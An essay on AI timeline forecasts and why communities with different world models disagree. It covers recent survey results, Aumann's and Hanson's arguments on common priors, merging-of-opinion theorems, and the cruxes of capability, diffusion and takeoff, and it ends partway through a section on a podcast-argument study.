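# AI forecasts as a common reference for communities that hold different models of the world

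## What a common forecast is for, and how far apart the forecasts are

AI forecasts give dates and probabilities for what artificial intelligence will be able to do and how it will change the economy and society. Survey researchers have polled AI scientists since 2016, online platforms collect predictions from volunteers, and small research groups publish models that extrapolate measured trends. Officials, companies and charities read these forecasts when they decide how soon they need to prepare. The forecasts differ by decades, partly because people know different things about AI and partly because they already held different beliefs about technology and institutions, and a forecast that looks sensible to one group can look worthless to another. It is an open question whether any forecast can serve all of these groups.

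A *forecast* here means a probability for an event that people can later check, or the date by which the forecaster gives the event a stated probability. That probability is usually 50%, which makes the date the forecaster's median. A *world model* is a person's or group's beliefs about what causes what, which they use to turn evidence into expectations. (Engineers also use the phrase for a component of some AI systems.) A *background assumption* is a belief that a forecast depends on and that the forecaster usually leaves unsaid.

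*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, examines predictions of how AI models would score on benchmarks, the standard tests of the field. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. But two people can predict the same scores and still expect human-level AI at very different times, if one thinks benchmarks track progress towards it and the other thinks they mostly don't. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between the forecaster Eli Lifland and Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI, and it is a difference that readers could not find in their benchmark forecasts.

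### Who makes the forecasts

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. Good Judgment Inc. picks them by their past results. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites work by Mellers and colleagues which found that they stayed accurate over several years.

AI researchers build or study AI systems, and the largest surveys count anyone who has published at a leading conference or journal. The surveys probably undercount staff of the frontier companies, who publish there less and less, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the Hungarian business site Portfolio's article on the latest survey.

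Economists mostly forecast AI's effects on growth, productivity and jobs, and they tend to expect those effects to be modest. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 survey of 69 economists and several other groups. Even if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030, only AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year.

Forecasters close to the AI safety movement, which works to prevent AI catastrophes, often build explicit models in which AI speeds up its own development. The best known of these forecasters are at the AI Futures Project, a small research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025.

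Scholars who see AI as a normal technology expect it to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. The label comes from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

A *community* here is a group of forecasters or readers who share background assumptions, sources and standards of evidence. People in the same profession may belong to different communities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. The interviewees agreed that AI systems might one day improve themselves, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that explosive growth would follow. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure that divide, but they are reason enough to be careful with general claims about what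 AI researchers think.

### The case for a reference set

Ezra Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs several of the surveys discussed below. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he argues that decision-makers already rely on forecasts, usually without writing them down. A congressional hearing on the risks of AI makes sense only if the risk is large enough to matter for policy. Yet the speakers rarely give their own figure for the risk, so a listener can't tell whether two of them disagree about its size or about the remedy.

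Karger responds by publishing a "reference set of probabilities" that records what experts and forecasters with a good record think. Both groups might be wrong, but a reader can still use their forecasts to start an argument, by saying that she is much less worried than they are or that they have overlooked something large. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held in 2022, produced such a set. Domain experts put the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%.

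He compares this with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected expectations of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. The comparison seems fair for tracking how beliefs change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. One question asked people to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Repeating the question made it possible to see which group moved more.

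The comparison is a weaker guide to the truth, because nobody will ever be able to check a forecast of extinction against the event. Someone who forecasts inflation, by contrast, finds out within a year or so how far off she was, and readers can discount her next forecast accordingly. Karger concedes that researchers don't know how to elicit good forecasts of very improbable events, and that the XPT figures may be too high or too low.

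Karger wants a common forecast so that people can locate their disagreement, and it can serve that purpose even if planners don't need an agreed number. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that defence planners prepare for plausible and dangerous contingencies without first settling how probable they are. They add that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may still choose differently, because they have different aims, constraints and tolerance for risk. Both points are right, but they don't count against the use Karger proposes. If two officials accept the same probability and still want different policies, they have learned that more forecasting won't settle their disagreement.

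### A number, a question, a record

Groups with different world models might agree on a number, such as a 10% probability of some event. They might share a question, if they accept its *resolution criteria*, the written rules for deciding the answer. Or they might share a record of what each group predicted and what then happened. Groups that disagree about the number may still share the question or the record, but people often don't distinguish between these and conclude that the groups have nothing in common.

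The LEAP survey of spring 2026 asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public when an AI model will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The question concerns the *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks this measure, so its results can settle the question for all three groups even though their forecasts differ.

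The panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. These forecasts were within half an hour of each other, while the same groups' answers to the eight-hour question were up to nine years apart. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's model Mythos. This passed the public's median with more than seven months of the year left, and gave all three groups reason to think their forecasts were too low.

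The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored XPT participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked only at AI over the previous 18 months and judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone can accept both results and still find the superforecasters' 1% for extinction absurdly low, or the experts' 6% absurdly high, because accepting them doesn't require believing that skill at three-year questions carries over to questions about 2100.

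A probability is harder for a reader to accept than a question or a track record. To adopt someone else's probability, she must share the assumptions behind it or trust the forecaster. To accept a question, she only has to agree on what would count as an answer, and to accept a track record, she only has to agree that someone scored the forecasts honestly. A *common reference* can be any of the three, as long as opposed groups accept it as a starting point for argument.

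### The latest forecasts

Most of the public debate is about the number, especially the arrival date of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. The table lists four recent sources. The LEAP figures come from its spring 2026 survey. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecast to much earlier dates. Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts and update them continuously, and Sarma and colleagues give a rough figure for its AGI questions.

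The remaining source is the long-running survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Its latest round, published in September 2026, collected answers from 1,580 researchers in December 2024. The definitions in the table are AI Impacts' own. The condition comes from the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025).

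| Group and source | Date | Exact target | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Survey April–May 2026, publication June 2026 | Over half of LEAP panellists agree that a commercially available AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | This happens before 2100 (median probability 80%) | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
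| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | Same | Same | Same (80%) | Median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | Same | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Presumably the same | 35–65% before 2028 |
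| Metaculus forecasters (Sarma and colleagues) | Early 2026 | "Weak" and "strong" AGI, by capability thresholds that in some cases include robotics | None given | About five years from 2025, so around 2030 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey (Portfolio) | Survey December 2024, publication September 2026 | High-level machine intelligence: AI can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Science continues undisrupted (2023 wording) | Median 2042 |
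| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey (Portfolio) | Same | Full automation of labour: for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply | Presumably the same | Median 2098 |

The 23-year gap in the last column between the AI Futures Project and the LEAP experts doesn't measure how far apart their views are, because their targets differ. They may still be far apart. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to replace the research staff of an AI company. The LEAP target covers every desk job in the economy, sets a ceiling on cost, and requires a majority of a large panel to agree that the system exists. The AI Impacts target also includes physical work. Someone could expect the researcher in 2027 and the rest much later if she thought that shortages of computing power would delay everything after it. The AI Futures Project expects the later steps to follow quickly, but readers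 can't see that background assumption from the date alone.

The two medians in the AI Impacts rows come from the same survey but are 56 years apart, which shows how much the target matters. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it.

People also often confuse what AI can do with what it is used for. The blogger Scott Alexander forecasts the two separately in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be capable of 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that it will then take less than ten more years for AI to do half of those jobs. An economist who forecasts employment and an engineer who forecasts capability could therefore name years a decade apart even if they agreed on both questions.

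The conditions on these forecasts also matter. LEAP's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that condition, the probability of AGI is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065, so the 50% date falls between those years. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers don't strictly multiply. The AI Futures condition could matter more, because a reader who expects governments or companies to slow development can accept the project's forecast and still not expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

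The forecasts were also made at different times. The AI Impacts respondents answered almost two years before the AI Futures Project published its update, and a lot happened in between. The project's own forecasts show how quickly a forecast can become outdated. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone, the automation of coding, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described their timelines as only slightly shorter. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, largely because of AI, and Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The LEAP panel had answered in the spring, and the published figures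 don't show whether its median would be earlier today.

Even people who read the same METR report with similar sympathies did not all reach the same forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the update went in the right direction but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Better definitions would narrow the spread in the table, but probably not eliminate it. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. In a later project that Karger describes, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposed views of AI risk and asked them the same questions. Both sides gave almost the same probability (90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned) that by 2100 AI would exceed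 human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. But the concerned side initially put the risk that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, while the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

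## Why the same evidence can leave two groups further apart

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptics and concerned forecasters who began far apart on the risk of an AI catastrophe. The two sides barely converged after talking, even though each presumably knew things that the other didn't. The premises of a 1976 theorem, which implies that they should have converged, help to explain why they didn't.

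### Aumann's theorem

Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) considers two people who each assign a probability to the same event. Each starts with a *prior*, the probabilities she holds before she learns anything the other doesn't know. She then updates her prior on new information by Bayes' rule to get a *posterior*. Aumann proved that if the two have the same prior, and their posteriors for the event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they learned entirely different things and don't tell each other what they learned.

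Two people's probabilities are *common knowledge* when each person knows both, each knows that the other knows both, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their probabilities, and trust each other, meet this requirement. Without common knowledge, the result can fail. Aumann gives a small example in which one person's probability is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. They can still differ because the second person isn't sure that the first knows his.

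The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that both people commonly know they are in. This set divides into parts, one for each piece of information the first person might have received. Her posterior must be the same number, q₁, in every part, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given the whole set is an average of her posteriors, so it is also q₁. The same reasoning for the second person gives q₂. Both have calculated the probability of the same event given the same set, using the same prior, so q₁ = q₂. If their priors were different, q₁ and q₂ could differ.

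Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias is equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Agreement takes longer if neither knows how often the other tossed the coin, because 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four. But if they keep announcing their revised numbers, the theorem implies that the numbers will eventually match. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), describe someone's opinion as a powerful summary of everything she knows.

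Forecasting communities come fairly close to meeting the second premise, because they publish their probabilities and read each other's, though they may not always trust them. But the *common prior* premise plainly fails. A prior in this theory covers everything a person could later learn, including what a benchmark score would imply about other kinds of work and how quickly companies adopt new tools. A world model is therefore part of the prior, so two communities with different world models don't have a common prior.

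One could resist this conclusion by adopting the game theorist John Harsanyi's view, which Aumann discusses, that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. On this view, an economist doubts explosive growth because of everything she has read about earlier technologies, and an engineer who had read the same things would share her doubts. Aumann was unsure. He thought his theorem might count against equal priors, since people who respect each other do "disagree heartily", but he also noted that they may suspect each other of systematic bias. He added that reconciling probabilities makes sense if people exchange information by doing so, but not if they simply have different priors.

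Most economic models nevertheless assume that people share a common prior. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people in their models differ in their tastes but not in their prior probabilities, although the standard theory of choice derives both in the same way.

### Where a prior comes from

Hanson has tried to show that rational people can't simply retreat to different priors. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks what someone may believe about how she came to have hers. She might think, for example, that she inherited her mother's optimism rather than her father's pessimism by pure chance. Standard models can't express this thought, because in them everyone's prior is common knowledge from the start. Hanson therefore introduces a *pre-prior*, which holds the probabilities that a person would assign before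 she learned which priors she and everyone else had. He then imposes a single condition, which he calls *pre-rationality*:

qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

Here pᵢ is person i's prior, qᵢ is her pre-prior and E is any event. The condition requires her prior to equal her pre-prior updated on who received which prior.

Only her own prior appears on the right-hand side. So once she knows her own prior, she must think other people's priors contain no further information about the event. She must also think her own prior would have been different only if the event had really been more or less likely.

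Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can believe that nature was equally likely to have swapped their priors whether the universe is finite or infinite. Each has to believe that his own prior is correlated with the truth, and that the other's is only to the extent that it is correlated with his. If their priors came from their genes, they have no grounds for believing this, because the rules of inheritance treat them alike. Hanson thinks much the same holds for attitudes that children copy from the adults around them. He concludes that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior. He doesn't assume they share a pre-prior, since the condition only requires each person's own beliefs to be consistent with one another.

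The same question applies to AI forecasters. Suppose an economist and a machine-learning researcher each think they entered their field mostly by luck. Under Hanson's condition, neither may treat her field's assumptions as a prior that needs no defence. Each may keep any *information* her training gave her, but she could share it with the other.

The writer Wei Dai objected with the example of a robot whose programmer tosses a coin to decide whether it will believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The robot knows that this toss has no bearing on other coins, so it can't satisfy Hanson's condition, although its beliefs violate no law of probability. Wei Dai also complained that Hanson doesn't explain how someone who fails the condition could come to meet it. Abram Demski, who discusses both objections in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, agrees with Hanson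 that something is wrong with the robot's position, but doubts that a rule about pre-priors can bind people who don't have any. Hanson answered that researchers have to collect the requirements of rationality one at a time, and that it is too much to ask for a procedure that makes anyone fully rational from any starting point.

Demski also reports a more basic objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk. Yudkowsky argues that every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, so a person needn't give up a prior just because the process that produced it was biased.

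These objections seem strong enough to show that Hanson hasn't established a duty to share a prior. His argument still makes it harder to end a discussion by saying that the two sides have different priors, because each can ask why the other's assumptions should be any better suited to AI. The two sides will often have an answer. The researcher can say that she has seen the systems improve from close up, and the economist that he has seen people overestimate earlier technologies. They then disagree about the origins of their priors, as Hanson says they must, and they still don't have a common one. (Whether either should defer to the other is a further question.)

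### Five benchmark results

People who start from different priors might still converge as results come in. Whether they do depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. To update, a person multiplies the odds she gives the hypothesis by the likelihood ratio of the result.

In an invented example, two groups consider the hypothesis that AI progress will be fast. Group A gives it 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and group B gives it 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Five independent benchmark results then come in, and each meets a target set beforehand. Suppose first that both groups use a likelihood ratio of 3 for each result. Together the results multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, so A's odds rise to 364.5 to 1 and B's to about 12.8 to 1.

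Now suppose B uses a ratio of 1.125, because it expects such results whether or not progress is fast. Five results then multiply B's odds by only 1.8.

| Results so far | A (ratio 3) | B, if its ratio is 3 | B, if its ratio is 1.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 13.6% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 93.1% | 32.1% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 58.7% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 81.0% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 92.7% | 8.7% |

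When both groups read the results the same way, they finish 7 percentage points apart. When they read them differently, the gap grows from 55 points to 91. Group B has updated in the right direction every time and made no arithmetic mistakes, but at this rate it would need 25 successes in a row to reach even odds.

The second row shows a smaller effect. The first result widens the gap from 55 points to 68, even though both groups use the same likelihood ratio. This happens because A starts near the middle of the scale, where a given piece of evidence moves a probability furthest. Somebody who compared the groups' probabilities after one result might wrongly conclude that they were reading it differently. Comparing odds is safer, because if both groups use a ratio of 3, A's odds stay 28.5 times as high as B's throughout.

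The two ratios could come from the following beliefs. Both groups think AI would have a 90% chance of meeting each target if progress were fast. If progress were slow, A would put the chance at 30% and B at 80%. So A's ratio is 90/30 = 3 and B's is 90/80 = 1.125. The groups disagree about the evidence only because they disagree about what slow progress would look like.

A record of their benchmark forecasts wouldn't help much to decide between them. Before the first result, A would have given a run of five successes a probability of 35.5%, and B would have given it 34.1%. A would now give success on a sixth benchmark a probability of 90%, and B would give it 81%. Their benchmark forecasts remain fairly close, while their probabilities for the hypothesis are 91 points apart. Epoch AI saw the same kind of hidden difference between Eli Lifland and Mechanize.

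### When opinions merge

Five results are not many, and perhaps the groups would agree after five hundred. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic result on this question in 1962. They considered two people who watch the same unending sequence of observations, and assumed only that the two agree on which events have a probability above zero. Under this condition, both people are certain that after enough observations their opinions about the rest of the sequence will become close and remain close. This means that their probabilities for every future event, however complicated, will differ by at most a single margin, which can be as small as one likes.

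Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums this up as agreement among rational agents who are "not too opinionated". Their priors can be very different, as long as neither agent treats as impossible what the other treats as possible. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* also gives a one-sided version. If the first agent allows for everything the second considers possible, but not the other way round, only the second can be certain that their opinions will merge.

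Blackwell and Dubins warned that opinions about the distant future merge only once people have seen the data in between. If two people disagree today about which of two coins somebody is tossing, they also disagree about the thousandth toss. So the theorem gives no reason to expect agreement now about questions whose evidence lies decades ahead.

Groups A and B don't meet the condition of the theorem. A believes that AI will meet either 90% or 30% of the targets in the long run, so it considers a success rate of 80% impossible. B believes that the rate will be either 90% or 80%, and considers 80% very likely. Suppose that AI meets 80 of the first 100 targets. A expected about 90 successes or about 30, and 80 is much closer to 90, so A becomes almost certain that progress is fast. B expected about 90 or about 80, so its probability of fast progress falls below 0.1%. Both groups have applied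 Bayes' rule correctly to the same results, and they are now nearly certain of opposite conclusions.

### Uncertainty about what the evidence means

Group A looks foolish because it expected either 90 successes or 30, saw 80, and never asked whether its model was wrong. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) criticises the standard model of learning for this kind of rigidity, since people in that model attribute any surprising frequency to chance, however large the sample.

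Real people start to doubt their sources at some point. Acemoglu and his co-authors imagine a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three articles in it help to persuade her to promote a candidate. If the candidate had published 2,000 articles there, she would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. Readers of AI benchmarks may react similarly, seeing one high score on a hard test as progress but questioning what the tests measure when scores are high on all of them.

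The three economists therefore let people be unsure how often a signal occurs in each state of the world, and they let people give every possible frequency at least a little probability. This satisfies Blackwell and Dubins' condition, so the two people come to agree about future signals. They may still disagree about the state. After endless data they both know the true frequency of the signal, ρ, and each person's probability for the fast state settles at

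1 / (1 + (π_slow / π_fast) × (f_slow(ρ) / f_fast(ρ)))

where π stands for her prior probability of each state and f(ρ) for how likely she thought that frequency would be in that state. The second fraction is a likelihood ratio for the whole body of evidence. More data can't change it, because it depends on what she believed about the link between signals and states before she saw any of them.

This can matter a great deal even when both people are almost sure how to read the signals. In the paper's main example, two people assign prior probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 to a state. Each is nearly certain that the share of signals pointing to the true state will fall within a narrow band, and each leaves a tiny probability that the signals are worthless. Their bands lie side by side without overlapping. If the observed share falls within the first person's band, she becomes almost certain of the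 state. The second person finds it outside his band, decides that the signals are worthless and goes back to his prior. Their probabilities end up about a third or more apart whatever the share turns out to be. Both can foresee this, so each is nearly certain of learning the truth while the other does not.

Acemoglu and his co-authors prove that, for any standard model, some arbitrarily small uncertainty has this effect, but they don't claim that every small uncertainty does. In one family of cases, the outcome depends on how much probability people give to frequencies far from the one they expect. If that probability falls quickly, as in a normal distribution, people still come to agree. If it falls slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, a surprising frequency is only moderate evidence for either state, and people go on disagreeing. Suppose two people both start at 50%, one expects the signals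 to be right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and the true figure is 90%. Under the paper's formula, with a Pareto distribution of exponent 2, the first person ends at nearly 100% and the second at about 74%. Acemoglu and his co-authors associate the slow decline with people who are unsure of the model itself, which describes most people who think about the effects of AI.

Two people can also agree closely for a long time before they drift apart. Early data give coarse information, which both read in nearly the same way, and they differ only over the finer detail in a large body of data. A common reference may therefore work for the next few years, provided that the groups start out with nearly the same reading of the evidence. But two communities that have agreed so far may still hold different models.

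### Saying beforehand what a result would mean

In all of these models, people decide what each possible observation would mean before they see it, but real people often decide afterwards. Acemoglu and his co-authors give the example of an economist who believes that peers have little influence on people. When a study finds a large influence, she is more likely to conclude that its data or methods are unreliable. Aumann reports a similar suggestion from the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think.

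An outsider can't easily tell these cases apart. A group that always expected good benchmark results ends at 8.7%, and so does a group that expected bad results but changed its mind about the benchmarks when good results arrived. The political scientist John G. Bullock makes the same point about voters, arguing that Bayesians needn't agree more as they learn, so continuing disagreement between partisans is never clear evidence of bias. He adds that most partisans are not Bayesians, although they respond to new information much more like Bayesians than one might expect.

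To share a common reference, the groups therefore have to agree on what a result would mean, and state it before the result arrives. For each possible result, they could write down how probable it would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. If A and B had done this, they would have seen that they disagreed about what to expect in a slow world, and that these benchmarks could hardly change B's mind. They could then have looked for a result that B considered unlikely in a slow world. B also couldn't have later dismissed a missed target as meaningless, because by its own figures a single miss should halve its odds of fast progress.

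This is much harder to do for real questions about AI than for the invented example. Nobody has a complete prior. Benchmark results are not independent, because one new model can raise the scores on many tests at once. The link between test scores and practical usefulness may also change as companies train their models differently, and data about the arrival of AGI will always be limited. A community has no single likelihood ratio, because its members may disagree about what a result means, and many of them will hear about it only from sources that have already interpreted it. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, a paper on the theory of learning, calls for models that restrict people's beliefs in ways that match how humans behave in experiments.

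People also can't say in advance how they will interpret a result that nobody has thought of. When one arrives, the groups have to argue about what it means, and each already knows which interpretation would suit it.

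## Which assumptions divide the forecasters

Two groups need to know which of their beliefs conflict before they can agree in advance on what a result would mean. In a study for RAND, Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement about AGI to three *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on a larger disputed question. The three are whether current methods are enough to build AGI, how fast AI would then spread through the economy, and how fast it would improve once it did AI research itself.

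Language models wrote most of the study's text. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 wrote drafts from the lead researcher's outlines. The human authors corrected wrong publication years, citations to papers that didn't exist and claims stated more confidently than the sources allowed, and each author checked every reference before publication. They noticed no consistent slant in the errors, though several models could have overlooked the same things. Daniel Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan both gave feedback, so people on opposite sides of the debate could object to the list of cruxes.

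### Three disputed questions

For years, models have improved predictably as companies trained them with more computing power and data. People who think current methods are enough to reach human-level AI see no reason for this to stop. Some who disagree expect a few new ideas to close the remaining gap. Others, like the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think language models can't plan and don't understand the physical world, and that only a different kind of system will reach human level. A few add that today's models couldn't invent such a system.

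Sarma and colleagues would watch whether the largest models can handle tasks unlike anything in their training, and in early 2026 they could still point to failures. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 62.7% under its standard conditions and 99.9% with context-management features designed by OpenAI (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

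This is hard to reconcile with a plateau, but it doesn't answer the question as Sarma and colleagues worded it, because we can't tell from a score whether computing power or a new idea produced it. People who expected a few targeted innovations and people who expected none can both cite the result as support. It should make people who thought deep learning was near its limits less confident. LeCun, at least, hasn't changed his mind. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, also from September 2026, he calls language models "not a viable path" to human intelligence.

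Optimists about the speed of diffusion argue that AGI could learn on the job, fit itself into an organisation and solve its own deployment problems. Sceptics reply that regulation, liability, retraining and factory construction take time however clever the software is. The evidence in the RAND study was mixed. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Researchers found that AI had hardly any effect on the Danish labour market up to early 2024.

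More recent studies find larger effects, but these are smaller by the time products reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Sceptics can cite the download figures, while optimists can answer that such data are a poor guide to systems that could themselves remove whatever keeps extra code from reaching users. If the optimists are right, the decisive evidence will come very late.

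Forecasters disagree about takeoff, or what happens after AI matches people at the main cognitive tasks. Those who expect a rapid takeoff think automated AI research will start a feedback loop that packs years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside a company before outsiders notice. Those who expect a gradual one think AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, then a great deal, with visible effects at each step. Still others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to slow progress, so that a decade or more could separate fully automated research from *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything.

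An economist and an AI researcher could both say they expect a "gradual" transition and have very different futures in mind. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines "gradual" to mean that the economy doubles within four years before it ever doubles within one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far above what the economists in Klement's summary expected.

In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues judged that AI did little AI research on its own, but that its share was growing. They suggested that people with long timelines should reconsider if that share passed half. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. An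 outside test had less favorable results. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on the questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

More automation doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, since companies may need it just to keep up their usual pace. But METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up is about progress itself, so it counts against the view that bottlenecks will cancel out the gains from automation, at least so far.

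Sarma and colleagues use the three cruxes to explain four typical positions.

| Position | Are current methods enough? | Spread through the economy | Growth of capabilities | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Yes, with small improvements | Probably fast | Fast, because AI speeds up research | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | No, but targeted innovations will do | Uncertain | Gradual | AGI from the mid-2030s to the 2040s |
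| Paradigm shift advocate, sceptical end | No, deep learning has fundamental limits | No position given | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | Progress may be fast | Slow | May be fast inside companies | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

The economic sceptic's date is for a different event than the other dates, so she may agree with the scaling maximalist about when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues treat these positions as ideal types and expect many experts to hold a mixture of them. They built the table from published arguments, so it doesn't show how often real people disagree about each question.

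### What experts disagree about in interviews

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure this. They took nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series whose guests include many AI researchers and executives, and had language models summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. The models then broke each argument down into a conclusion and its premises, adding any premises the speaker had left unstated. They labelled every premise as a current or past fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. DeepSeek and Claude did each step separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision.

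Next, the models paired every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one, whether or not the two speakers had met. When the conclusions conflicted, the models searched for conflicting premises. They classified a conflict between premises as a *root* disagreement if it would remain after the speakers had resolved their other disagreements.

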